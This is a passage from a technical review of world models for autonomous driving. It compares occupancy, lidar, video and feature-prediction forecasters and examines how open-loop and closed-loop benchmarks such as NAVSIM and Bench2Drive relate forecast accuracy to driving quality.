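OccWorld's forecast is much better than a copy of the present after one second, but only two percentage points better after three. The version without labels fails mainly because its perception network can't build a useful grid to forecast from. It scores 0.3% for the present moment too. Zheng and colleagues also report that OccWorld cannot predict new vehicles entering the scene. Using a more detailed grid of 100 by 100 tokens made the model reproduce the present more accurately but forecast the future less well.

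Lidar models avoid the labelling problem because the recorded next laser sweep provides the correct answer. *Copilot4D* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compresses each sweep into 128 by 128 tokens laid out as an overhead map. It trains a network to restore the original tokens after some are hidden and some of the others are replaced at random, again with a cross-entropy loss. To make a forecast, the network starts with every token hidden and fills in the frame over ten rounds. In each round it keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and it can revise earlier ones. This is a form of diffusion, a method that generates data by gradually removing noise. Copilot4D meets the narrow definition of a world model because it takes the ego vehicle's future positions as an input.

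On Argoverse 2's lidar data, Copilot4D's one-second forecasts had a median depth error of 15 centimetres, compared with 24 for the previous best model. Copilot4D's mean error was much larger, at 1.61 metres, because most of its predicted depths were almost right but a minority were badly wrong. These scores don't distinguish errors on hedges from errors on moving cars. This is a typical weakness in how lidar forecasts are scored, because most of the points come from road surface and buildings, so a model can miss a cyclist and still score well.

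*UnO* (Agro, Sykora and colleagues, 2024) learns from unlabelled lidar to estimate whether any chosen point in space will be occupied at any chosen moment, rather than using a fixed grid. With some extra training it can also predict types of object, and it outperformed fully supervised models by the widest margin when labels were scarce. Feng and colleagues list lidar as its only input, which makes it a passive model.

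### One video forecast from start to finish

Video models predict what the car's cameras will record. GAIA-2 shows how this works at the unprotected left turn.

An encoder **compresses** about one second of video, which is 24 frames from each of the car's five cameras. For each camera, it turns 31 million colour values into 80,640 numbers, 384 times fewer. These numbers form three blocks, called latents, and each latent covers eight frames.

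**Add noise.** This step happens only in training, where the recording supplies the true future latents $x$. The trainer keeps the earlier latents intact and mixes the later ones with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^\tau = \tau x + (1-\tau)\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the true future. The network receives the mixture, the intact past and the ego vehicle's actions, and it must predict the direction from the noise to the true future, $v = x - \epsilon$. The loss is the squared error, $\lVert v - \hat v \rVert^2$. Suppose one number in the latents is 0.8, its noise is −0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.25. The mixture is then −0.1 and the target $v$ is 1.2. Moving the remaining three-quarters of the way gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the true value. This method is called flow matching and is closely related to diffusion.

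In use, the future latents begin as pure noise, and the network denoises them under a proposed ego path. Suppose the planner proposes a turn at 5 metres per second with a radius of 12 metres. GAIA-2 puts speed and curvature on logarithmic scales from −1 to 1, where these values have magnitudes of 0.53 and 0.96. Given these values, the network estimates the direction $\hat v$ and moves the latents slightly along it, repeating this for 50 steps. The early steps settle the layout and motion, and the later ones fill in detail. Different starting noise leads to a different future, so the oncoming car may brake in one sample and keep coming in another.

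**Decode.** A second network turns the latents back into frames. It processes neighbouring latents together so that the video doesn't jump every eight frames.

GAIA-2 handles six latents at a time, so it builds longer forecasts in repeated passes. Each pass uses three past latents to generate three new ones, which cover about a second of video and become the past for the next pass. At 25 frames per second, an eight-second forecast needs 25 new latents, which takes nine passes and 450 runs of a network with 8.4 billion parameters. This produces one possible future under one candidate path. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that generating video in near real time remains computationally intensive.

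Wayve trained GAIA-2 on about 25 million two-second clips, or 14,000 hours, using 256 high-end graphics processors. The model continued an existing clip in only 20% of its training exercises. In 70% it generated a scene from scratch, and in 10% it filled in a masked area. The published scores are also for scenes generated from scratch. They measure how closely the video resembles real footage, how natural the motion is, and whether vehicles appear where the user placed them. They don't measure whether an oncoming car went on to do what the model predicted. Wayve built GAIA-2 as a simulator, and these tests are reasonable for that purpose, but they leave its accuracy as a forecaster unknown.

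The model's predecessor, GAIA-1, converted video into discrete tokens and used diffusion only to generate the final frames. *Vista* (2024) presents another action-controlled model that can also score proposed actions. The paper lists the amount of computation required and the loss of image quality over time among the model's limitations. These models typically fail by producing plausible but incorrect video. Russell and colleagues report occasional inconsistencies, particularly in long or complex scenes.

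### Predicting features instead of pictures

Models in the last family predict only a learned summary of the future, since a planner doesn't need to know how every leaf on a tree will move. Zidan and colleagues connect this idea to Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict the representation of missing or future data instead of the data itself.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*, apply a similar idea in a system called LAW. An encoder turns camera images into features $z_t$, from which the system plans an ego path. A further network predicts the next features from the current ones and that path. When the next frame arrives, the encoder computes the features that the network should have predicted, and training reduces the difference:

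$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

This part needs no human labels. The main purpose is to train a better encoder, so the car may not have to run the predictor on the road.

The loss has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every scene the same features. Every prediction would then be perfect but useless. LAW has some protection against this because it must also plan a good ego path from the same features. Another problem is that people can't tell from a list of features whether it includes the cyclist, so developers have to judge the model by how well the car drives, or train another network to translate the features into something people can read.

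### How errors build up, and what developers do about it

Zidan and colleagues list compounding error among the field's persistent problems. A simple model shows why it matters. Let $e_t$ be the error after $t$ steps, $\delta$ the new error that each step adds, and $L$ the factor by which a step enlarges the error already there:

$$e_{t+1} = L e_t + \delta$$

If each half-second step adds 10 centimetres of error and earlier errors persist without growing ($L = 1$), an eight-second rollout ends with an error of 1.6 metres. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 20% ($L = 1.2$), the final error is 8.7 metres.

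Errors grow like this because the model is trained to predict the next step from recorded states, but in a rollout it has to start from its own output. People seldom drive with two wheels on the kerb, so once a simulated car has drifted there, the training data contains few examples of how to get back. A rollout can also differ from the recording without being wrong, since the oncoming driver didn't brake but might have, and a rollout in which the car brakes may be just as good.

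One remedy is to train on imperfect inputs. Wu and colleagues sometimes replace a correct token with a similar one, so that SMART learns to continue from a slightly wrong position. In their tests, this raised the interaction score from 0.70 to 0.75 for a model trained on nuPlan data and tested on Waymo data, but it did not help a model trained and tested on Waymo data. For a similar reason, Copilot4D is trained 40% of the time to restore damaged past and future frames together.

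Since 2025, much of the work on traffic models has trained them on their own rollouts. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes the main methods. CAT-K takes the model's most probable tokens at each step, picks the one that leads closest to the recorded position, and trains the model to recover from there. RoaD samples many rollouts and keeps those that stay near the recording. SMART-R1 and RLFTSim use reinforcement learning, with the Sim Agents realism score as the reward. Because these two models are trained to raise that score, a gain on it is weaker evidence that their traffic is more realistic.

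*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) argues that staying close to the recording limits what the model can explore. If a recorded driver could have yielded but didn't, for example, yielding may gradually vanish from the simulation. To counter this, Flow-ERD trains the model on its own rollouts with an extra term that rewards variety. RIFT also preserves variety, but it rolls candidate futures forward without letting the other agents react, as *ForSim* (2026) points out.

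A car on the road discards each forecast within a fraction of a second and starts again from new sensor data, so only the first few seconds of a rollout need to be good. A simulator has no new sensor data to correct its rollout, so errors can build up for as long as the test lasts.

### The four families compared

| Family | What the model represents | Labels it needs | Reported computing cost | Ease of checking |
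|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion tokens (SMART) | Tracked agents and map lines | Tracked boxes and maps | Under 10 ms per half-second step | Easy: software can count collisions and cars that leave the road |
| Occupancy (OccWorld, UnO) and lidar (Copilot4D) | Filled space or laser points | From dense labels (OccWorld's best camera version) to none (UnO, Copilot4D) | OccWorld: 18 frames a second from ready-made grids, 2.8 from cameras. Copilot4D: 10 rounds per frame | Moderate: the next scan gives the answer, but static surfaces dominate the average |
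| Video (GAIA-1, GAIA-2, Vista) | Camera images | None for the video itself, though GAIA-2 also uses automatically detected boxes and scene descriptions | GAIA-2: 50 runs of an 8.4-billion-parameter network per second of video | Hard: people can watch the result, but realism is not accuracy |
| Learned features (LAW) | A summary that people can't read | None for the prediction loss | Small beside video, because the model draws no images | Hardest: mostly through the driving that results |

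### A real change or a new name?

Researchers disagree about what a world model is. According to Zidan and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers often mean a transition function plus a reward predictor, while others mean any general-purpose simulator. Feng and colleagues define a driving world model as one that rolls the scene forward under hypothetical actions. Yet their formula for its core tasks takes only past camera and lidar data as input, not actions, and outputs the next scene and the ego vehicle's path. Their survey even includes BEVControl, which generates a picture from an overhead layout, an image and text.

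MotionLM can predict how one agent responds to another's fixed path, so it meets the narrow definition of a world model, although the paper presents it as motion forecasting. It is therefore a good baseline for other world models, which should do something MotionLM can't if they are to count as a real advance.

| Model | Forecasts things that perception has not tracked? | Accepts an ego path chosen by a planner? |
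|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | No | Yes, by fixing one agent's path |
| SMART | No | Yes, by replacing the ego vehicle's tokens |
| OccWorld | Yes | No, it predicts the ego path itself |
| UnO | Yes | No |
| Copilot4D | Yes | Yes |
| GAIA-1, GAIA-2, Vista | Yes | Yes |
| LAW | Possibly, but the features are hard to inspect | Yes |

SMART is a joint forecaster that has become a good simulator, but it represents no more of the street than MotionLM does. OccWorld and UnO can forecast the space that a mattress or a parked trailer fills, which a list of paths can't represent. At the left turn, however, a planner can't use them to compare turning with waiting, as it can with MotionLM.

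Copilot4D and the video models combine the two abilities, and for them the new name reflects a real change in what a forecast can contain. The evidence that they predict the consequences of an action is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested Copilot4D with the ego vehicle's recorded path, so the scores don't measure how good its forecast would be for a different path. Russell and colleagues show a GAIA-2 video in which the ego vehicle steers into oncoming traffic and the approaching vehicle swerves to avoid a crash. The reaction is plausible, but there is no recording of what a real driver would have done.

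## Does a more accurate forecast make the car drive better?

A forecast helps only if it leads the car to drive better, and distance errors don't measure that. Suppose the car is about to pass a cyclist who will swing out around a parked van. The car is 2 metres wide and the cyclist 0.6, so they touch if their centres come within 1.3 metres of each other sideways. If the car keeps its present speed, it will draw level with the cyclist in three seconds. The cyclist will then be 1.1 metres to the right of the car's centreline, so they will collide.

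Two forecasts each misplace the cyclist by one metre, so they have the same final error, and neither counts as a miss. The first puts the cyclist a metre too far along the road, which is still in the car's path, so the planner slows down. The second puts the cyclist a metre too far to the right, which leaves an apparent gap of 0.8 metres. A planner that accepts a gap of that size drives on and hits the cyclist.

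Planning-aware measures compare plans instead of positions. The scorer runs the planner twice, once on the forecast and once on what really happened, and measures how much the two plans differ. If the planner would brake with probability $q$ given the truth and $r$ given the forecast, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D = q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

With $q = 0.9$, a forecast that leaves the planner 90% likely to brake scores 0, and one that lowers this to 10% scores 1.76. A related method gives more weight to errors about agents that the planner reacts to strongly. The result depends on which planner the scorer uses. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) also object in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* that such measures still rely on recordings, in which the car's choices can't affect anyone.

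### Early tests with a planner attached

Tran and colleagues therefore connected eight forecasters, ranging from constant velocity to neural networks, to two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded streets. They trained the networks on traffic from the same simulator. The RVO planner treated each forecast as certain, while the DESPOT planner allowed for uncertainty. Each experiment tested every forecaster in 50 scenarios, and the driving score averaged safety, speed and comfort.

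A forecaster's average error on recorded traffic had no significant correlation with its driving score. With the DESPOT planner, less accurate forecasters tended to produce better driving. Lower error went with better driving only when the error was measured while the car was using the forecaster to drive. A forecaster influences how the car drives, which influences how other agents behave, so each forecaster has different situations to predict.

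Tran and colleagues call this the dynamics gap, and they attribute 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving to it with the RVO planner and 70% with DESPOT. These percentages are not shares of a whole, since by the same method they attribute another 70% with RVO to allowing several predicted paths, which brings the total to 147%. Their DESPOT figures also imply a correlation of only about −0.5 between forecast error while driving and driving quality, which is weak evidence from eight forecasters.

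*Closing the Loop*, by Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), tested newer forecasters on 50 interactive scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs. One planner used only each agent's most likely path, while a contingency planner prepared for several paths and delayed committing to one. The driving score runs from 0 to 1.

| Forecaster | minADE on its own test data (m) | Driving score, single-path planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
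|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' true future | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR with 86% fewer parameters | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple physics | 2.23 to 3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With the single-path planner, the car drove as well using simple physics forecasts as it did using MTR. That planner crashed in 12% of scenes even when it received the agents' true future, so better forecasting could not have prevented all of its crashes. With the contingency planner, the car drove better using any of the neural networks than using simple physics, so accuracy did help up to a point. Driving got worse only once the average forecast error in the simulation passed about 1.3 metres.

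The ranking among the networks is less certain. With the contingency planner, MTR crashed in 8% of scenes and its small version in 2%, but those figures represent only four crashes and one. The result suggests that the small model was no worse, but doesn't show that it was better. The other agents also replayed their recorded movements, so the test left out most of the dynamics gap.

Autobot's forecasts changed the most from one moment to the next, and Autobot scored lowest with the single-path planner. Bouzidi and colleagues show a planner that keeps switching between manoeuvres because the forecast keeps changing. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between forecast consistency and driving performance. Both results can be right, since a planner that commits to one path depends more on that path staying the same.

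### Good scores without looking at the road

In another group of early tests, models planned the ego vehicle's path from sensor data, and researchers scored each plan by its distance from the path the human driver took. These tests usually used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that used no cameras, lidar or map. Its 21 input numbers encoded the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average error over three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two leading models that used cameras.

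Zhai and colleagues call their model "an impractical toy". It scored well because most of the test was driving straight. The driving command it was given also helped, because the scorers derived it from where the human driver would be three seconds later. The collision check was so coarse that it registered about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although no driver had hit anything.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed past positions from a blind network's input, and it still matched VAD and UniAD. When they replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its perception collapsed, but its planned paths scored almost as well as before. When they changed the speed input to 100 metres per second, the plans became absurd. They also introduced a new measure, how often the planned paths crossed the kerb. The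 blind network did worse on this, crossing in 2.9% of cases compared with 1.6% for UniAD.

These results are evidence against the easy test scenes more than against open-loop testing itself. *DriveE2E* (2025) used more varied driving, where Zhai and colleagues' blind network had both the largest distance error and the worst closed-loop result, successfully completing 1% of its routes.

### NAVSIM: replaying the scene around a new plan

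NAVSIM has largely replaced those distance scores. A model receives real camera and lidar data and plans four seconds of driving, once. Software moves a simulated car along that plan while all the other agents repeat their recorded movements. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the score for each scene is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

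- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by what a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover.
- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and direction.
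- **C** (comfort) depends on limits for acceleration and jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes.

At the left turn, going smoothly through a safe gap with progress of 0.9 scores 0.96. Creeping forward safely with progress of 0.2 scores 0.67. Turning into an oncoming car scores 0, however comfortable the ride, because the safety terms multiply everything else.

The developers dropped scenes in which a car at constant velocity scored above 0.8 or the human driver scored below 0.8. The constant-velocity score fell from 79% to 22%, while the human score rose from 91% to 95%. The benchmark is therefore much harder than nuScenes to pass without observing the car's surroundings.

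*S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the PDMS formula is applied to each scene before the results are averaged. Applying it instead to the averaged subscores of SparseDriveV2, a leading model in 2026, gives 90.3, but the model's actual PDMS is 92.0.

The extended version, EPDMS, adds checks for driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TLC), lane keeping (LK) and a second comfort measure (EC). *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the weights:

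$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{C}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The scorer also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This avoids penalising the car for crossing a line to pass a parked lorry, but it also excuses violations when the human drove badly. NAVSIM's second version adds another stage, in which the model plans again from synthetic images showing the view from positions the recorded car never occupied. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the two-stage score correlates strongly with closed-loop scores in nuPlan.

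Researchers disagree on whether the original test is closed-loop or open-loop. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes PDMS as a closed-loop score, while the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats it as open-loop evaluation with better measures. The survey's description fits better because the model never responds to the results of its own driving. The oncoming car at the left turn can't brake either, so the test counts a crash even if a real driver would easily have made room for the turn. FlowR2A also uses the score to build its training reward, so its PDMS is weaker evidence of good driving in general.

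In January 2026, *Driving on Registers* reported a PDMS of 94.6 for a camera-based model trained with extra simulated scenes. Human drivers score 95, so the original version of the benchmark has almost no room left to separate the best models.

### Bench2Drive: traffic that reacts

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, where the model drives step by step through computer-generated streets and the other agents respond. It has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of difficult interaction. The Driving Score averages

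$$\text{route completion} \times \prod_j p_j$$

over the routes, where each infraction $j$ multiplies the result by a penalty $p_j$. Hitting a pedestrian costs a factor of 0.5, hitting a vehicle 0.6 and running a red light 0.7. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route scores 60, while one that stops safely halfway scores 50. The success rate, which counts only routes with no infractions, is easier to interpret.

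Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for 15 models, including these:

| Model | PDMS | EPDMS | Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | not reported | 45.8 | 16% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 87.5 | 66.8 | 42% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 85.8 | 76.2 | 50% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 60% |
| DiffRefiner | not reported | 87.4 | 87.1 | 71% |
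| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 70% |

For the eight models with both scores, PDMS had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score. The older distance error correlated too weakly with the Driving Score to be used for ranking models. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36, although the seven results it lists give −0.14.

PDMS is clearly an improvement, but the 0.90 correlation overstates how reliable it is. That figure comes from only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Among the four models with the highest PDMS, the rank correlation is only 0.6. The extended score, EPDMS, also has exceptions. For example, SafeDrive and DiffRefiner are 0.1 points apart on EPDMS but 20 points apart on the Driving Score, though researchers may have tested different versions of a model on the two benchmarks.

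Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the Driving Score, and the collision term only 0.45. All eight models score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, so it barely distinguishes them, and its lower correlation doesn't mean collisions are unimportant. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's poor result to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also explain that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules used for these figures, so the cause is still unclear.

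Forecast accuracy may be a better predictor of driving performance within one family of models than across different designs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which prediction loss and closed-loop failures fell together as one design received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different designs. A team could therefore use an open-loop score to check whether a larger version of its own model is likely to drive better, but the score is little help in choosing between rival designs.

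Reactive tests also show differences in driving style that a replay can't show, because in a replay the recording fixes how far the car gets. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners in simulated motorway work zones. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, but one got further by driving more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions.

| Test | What the model receives | Do other agents react? | What the result can show | What it can't show |
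|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes distance error | Real sensor data | No | Similarity to one human driver | Whether a different path was safe |
| NAVSIM, original version | Real sensor data, once | No | Whether a four-second plan fits the recorded traffic | Recovery from errors, or negotiation with other drivers |
| NAVSIM, second version | Real data, then synthetic views | Not to the first plan as it unfolds | Whether the model copes with being slightly off course | Long interactions |
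| Bench2Drive | Computer-generated images | Yes, by simulated rules | Whether errors build up into crashes or stalling | Performance with real sensors and real drivers |

The best models in the table still commit an infraction or fail to finish on about three in ten Bench2Drive routes. The routes are deliberately difficult, so this rate doesn't estimate how often such a car would fail on public roads. Scores for the same model can differ by about five points between runs, more than the gap between SparseDriveV2 and DiffRefiner.

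### Does a good driver predict other cars at all?

A driving score doesn't show whether the model predicted anything, since a car can drive a long way by following the vehicle in front at a safe distance. Jeon, Kim and colleagues looked for predictions inside three models in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). One learned by copying human driving from Waymo's motion dataset, another by reinforcement learning, and the third was the traffic model SMART. The researchers ran the first two in GPUDrive, a fast simulator that replays scenes from the dataset.

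Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activations. They divided the area around the ego vehicle into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. For a nearby vehicle with internal features $h$, the probe gives square $l$ a score of $w_l \cdot h$, and the highest-scoring square is its prediction of where the vehicle will be one to four seconds later. They also ran the same kind of probe on the model's raw input. If the probe is more accurate on the internal features, the model has computed something about the future.

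More training data made both driving models safer. Increasing the number of training scenes from 100 to 80,000 cut the copying model's rate of collisions with vehicles from 18% to 7%. The probes improved much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copying model's probe scored below 0.1 for other vehicles and above 0.5 for the ego vehicle's future.

The reinforcement learning model is the clearest evidence that driving can improve without better forecasts. When its training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 scenes, its vehicle collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3%. Meanwhile, its advantage over the raw input in predicting where other vehicles would be three seconds later shrank from 0.070 to 0.006. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the model came to focus on the near future and its own plan.

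They also correlated the probe's advantage with how far each vehicle would be from the ego vehicle one second later. With 100 scenes, there was little relationship. With 10,000 or more, the models represented nearby vehicles better than distant ones, but still didn't separate approaching vehicles from receding ones. Before collisions, the probe's signal near the ego vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. Selection may explain part of this, because a model that detects the danger early may avoid the collision, which removes the case from the sample.

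To test whether the forecast affects the plan, the researchers added the probe's direction for a chosen square to another vehicle's internal features, as if the model had predicted that the vehicle would go there. They then read the ego plan with a second probe. The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the copying model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning model and 40 of 64 for SMART. Most of these tests moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the ego vehicle's way. The plan improved in 20 of the 34 cases where the researchers corrected a wrong prediction.

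These models do use their predictions of other vehicles, at least some of the time. But the researchers read the altered plans from a probe and did not drive them. They also give only examples of what random alterations do, so we can't tell how many of the 113 changes a random alteration would also have caused. The squares are almost three car lengths wide, which is too coarse for the cyclist in the opening example. The training data for the two driving models left out every scene with traffic lights, so it had no cases like the left turn on a green light.

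### When the tracks come from real perception

Tran et al. and Bouzidi et al. tested forecasters that received exact positions from a simulator. On the road, a detector finds objects in each frame and a tracker links the detections into paths, and both make errors.

Small errors in measured position grow into larger errors in the forecast. Consider a car that measures positions ten times a second, with a random error of about 10 centimetres each time. After a full second of measurements, its best estimate of another vehicle's speed is typically wrong by 0.1 metres per second, which adds 0.4 metres of error to a four-second forecast. If the vehicle has just emerged from behind a van and the tracker has only three measurements, the speed error is typically 0.7 metres per second and the forecast is off by 2.8 metres. Forecasts are therefore worst for vehicles that appear suddenly. A tracker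 can also swap the identities of two nearby cyclists and give each one the other's past, an error that more measurements don't fix.

Few studies measure how much forecasts worsen when their inputs contain errors, because the main forecasting benchmarks supply clean tracks. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* finds that academic researchers have paid too little attention to errors in detection, tracking, localisation and maps. In one direct comparison, the one-second score of OccWorld, the occupancy model, fell by more than half when it built the past grids from camera images instead of receiving the true ones. But the score counts roads and buildings as well as moving vehicles, so it doesn't measure how much worse a forecast of a cyclist's path would be.

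One argument for joint training is that some detection mistakes affect driving more than others. A detector trained by itself is penalised about as much for missing a parked car across the junction as for missing the cyclist beside the ego vehicle. If the detector is also trained on errors in the final plan, it can learn which objects matter. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues add that joint training lets modules share information that a list of tracks would discard, and that it resolves incompatibilities between modules.

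Joint training doesn't guarantee that the planner will use what perception provides. UniAD learns perception, prediction and planning together, and it has the lowest Driving Score of the eight models in Wang, Jiang and colleagues' comparison. VAD, which also learns all three, planned almost as well on nuScenes with blank images. A convincing test would run the same planner through the same scenes three times, once with true tracks, once with tracks from a separately trained detector, and once with a jointly trained system.

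## Does the car need to run the world model while it drives?

Developers use world models in three ways. The car can run the model on board. At the left turn, it would predict the results of turning now, turning after the next car and waiting, then pick the best option. But most world models are too slow to finish a forecast before a moving car needs it. Developers can instead make a network predict the future only during training, which teaches it what matters in a scene, and remove the predicting part before installing it. Or they can use the model as a simulator to train a driving policy, a network that turns observations directly into actions, and put only the policy in the car.

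On driving benchmarks, systems have performed as well, or almost as well, without running the world model while they drive. But these tests are narrow, and experiments with robots suggest that not running it could greatly reduce performance in unfamiliar situations.

### A tenth of a second

Suppose the car makes a new plan ten times a second. At 15 metres per second, it covers 1.5 metres between plans. If it imagines the result of every candidate path, the time each plan takes is roughly

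$$T = T_0 + N H c$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate paths, $H$ is the number of steps in each rollout, $c$ is the time per step for one candidate, and $T_0$ is a fixed cost for work such as processing the camera images. With 256 candidates and eight half-second steps, the model has to make 2,048 predictions. To finish in a tenth of a second it could spend no more than 0.05 milliseconds on each, even if $T_0$ were zero. GAIA-2, the video model, needs 450 runs of a very large network to imagine one eight-second future for one candidate.

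Predicting learned features takes much less computation than predicting pictures. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, tested three existing feature-predicting models on NAVSIM scenes. Two of them predict features for every small patch of the image and took 92 and 101 seconds per scene. The third, LeWM, compresses the whole image into one vector and took 0.7 seconds, but the paths it chose ended an average of 14.6 metres from where the human driver's path ended. Zhu and colleagues added a layer that cuts the number of patches by a factor of 16 and the features per patch by a factor of four. Their model took 0.8 seconds to roll 256 candidate paths forward by eight frames, or four seconds of driving. Trained on the same data as LeWM, its best version had an average final error of 4.5 metres.

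This is about a hundred times faster than the patch-based models but still eight times too slow. The car would travel 12 metres before the plan was ready, and that timing comes from an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The times reported for 256 to 8,192 candidates closely fit the formula above, with about 2.2 milliseconds per candidate plus a fixed 0.28 seconds, so considering even a single candidate would miss the deadline on that card.

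The test also relied on the real image recorded four seconds later, which a car would not have while driving. The planner picked the candidate whose predicted features were closest to those of that image. This is a sensible way to test a world model separately from a driving policy, but it leaves out the problem of judging which future is good. Even with this help, the model's EPDMS was 67.3 with 256 candidates and 72.9 with 8,192, while leading planners score about 91. The model scored lower partly because a path can end in the right place and still be unsafe on the way. Without the safety terms that multiply the rest of the score, the results were 84.1 and 86.5.

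*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes FastWorld, a model that evaluates the futures it predicts within the time limit. It proposes many paths but keeps only a few. For each of these, it predicts a future state in a single short jump, without a step-by-step rollout, and a small network uses that state to make a limited correction to the path's score. The system has 27 million parameters and runs at 132 frames per second on a consumer graphics card, or about 8 milliseconds per plan. Its PDMS is 92.2.

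So a car can run a world model while it drives, if the model predicts very little. A forecast that jumps only a short time ahead may end before the oncoming driver has reacted to the turn, and that reaction is what the planner most needs to foresee. Jia and colleagues also train FastWorld's final scores on simulator results, so its PDMS, like FlowR2A's, is weaker evidence of good driving.

Other researchers also run the forecast while the car drives. *ActWorld-JEPA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted features to re-rank candidate plans. *DA-WAM* (2026) argues that removing the predictor before deployment weakens the link between what a model has learned about the future and how it scores paths.

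### Learning to predict, then leaving it out

Zhu and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for removing the predictor. They discarded it, kept the compressing layer it had helped to train, and taught the network to copy human driving. This version scored an EPDMS of 85.4, compared with 80.2 when the layer started from random values. LAW, the feature-predicting system, works similarly.

The clearest early test came from robotics. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained video generator with five billion parameters and attached a smaller network that outputs a robot's movements. The combined model, known as a world-action model, learned in training both to generate the next video frames and to produce the right movements. An attention mask, which controls which vectors can draw on which others, hid the future frames from the action network, so the robot could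 run without generating video. For comparison, they built versions that generate future frames and use them to produce movements, and one that never learned to predict video.

*SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *SV-WAM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) both apply this idea to driving, starting from the same video generator. *SimWAM* uses one front camera, while *SV-WAM* uses six around the car.

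| Model and test | Score when it imagines the future at run time | Score when it doesn't | Gain from video prediction in training | Time per plan, with and without imagining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, simulated two-armed robot tasks (success rate) | 90.6% to 91.3% | 91.8% | 8.0 points | up to 810 ms; 190 ms |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM (PDMS) | 90.1 to 90.2 | 90.3 | 1.9 points | about 1,500 ms; 518 ms |
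| SV-WAM, NAVSIM (EPDMS) | 87.3 to 88.2 | 91.0 | 4.6 points | 848 ms; 342 ms |

For Fast-WAM and SimWAM, the scores with and without imagining are too close to tell which is better. On another set of simulated robot tasks, the versions of Fast-WAM that imagine were ahead by 0.4 and 0.9 points. SV-WAM has a larger gap, but its action network was using frames that were still partly noise. When the researchers raised the number of denoising steps from two to ten, the imagining version's score rose from 87.3 to 88.2. A half-finished forecast can apparently make a plan worse, but this is little evidence about the effect of a finished one.

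Training on video helped in all three cases. Zhao and colleagues also attached simple probes to the features that SimWAM computes from the current frame. After video training, the probes predicted the later movements of surrounding vehicles more accurately, so the network had learned something about the future that it could use without generating future frames.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that a planner can do without the imagined video. Yuan and colleagues write the imagine-first approach as

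$$p(a \mid o) = \int p(v \mid o)\, p(a \mid o, v)\, dv$$

leaving out the robot's instructions, where $a$ is the action, $o$ is the current observation and $v$ is the imagined video. The model generates $v$ from $o$, so the video contains no new information about the road. A network could in principle learn the left-hand side directly.

The formula also shows that in each run, the model predicts only one future and uses it to choose an action, rather than predicting a separate future for each candidate action and comparing them. The experiments therefore don't test whether a car at the left turn would benefit from comparing the consequences of turning and waiting.

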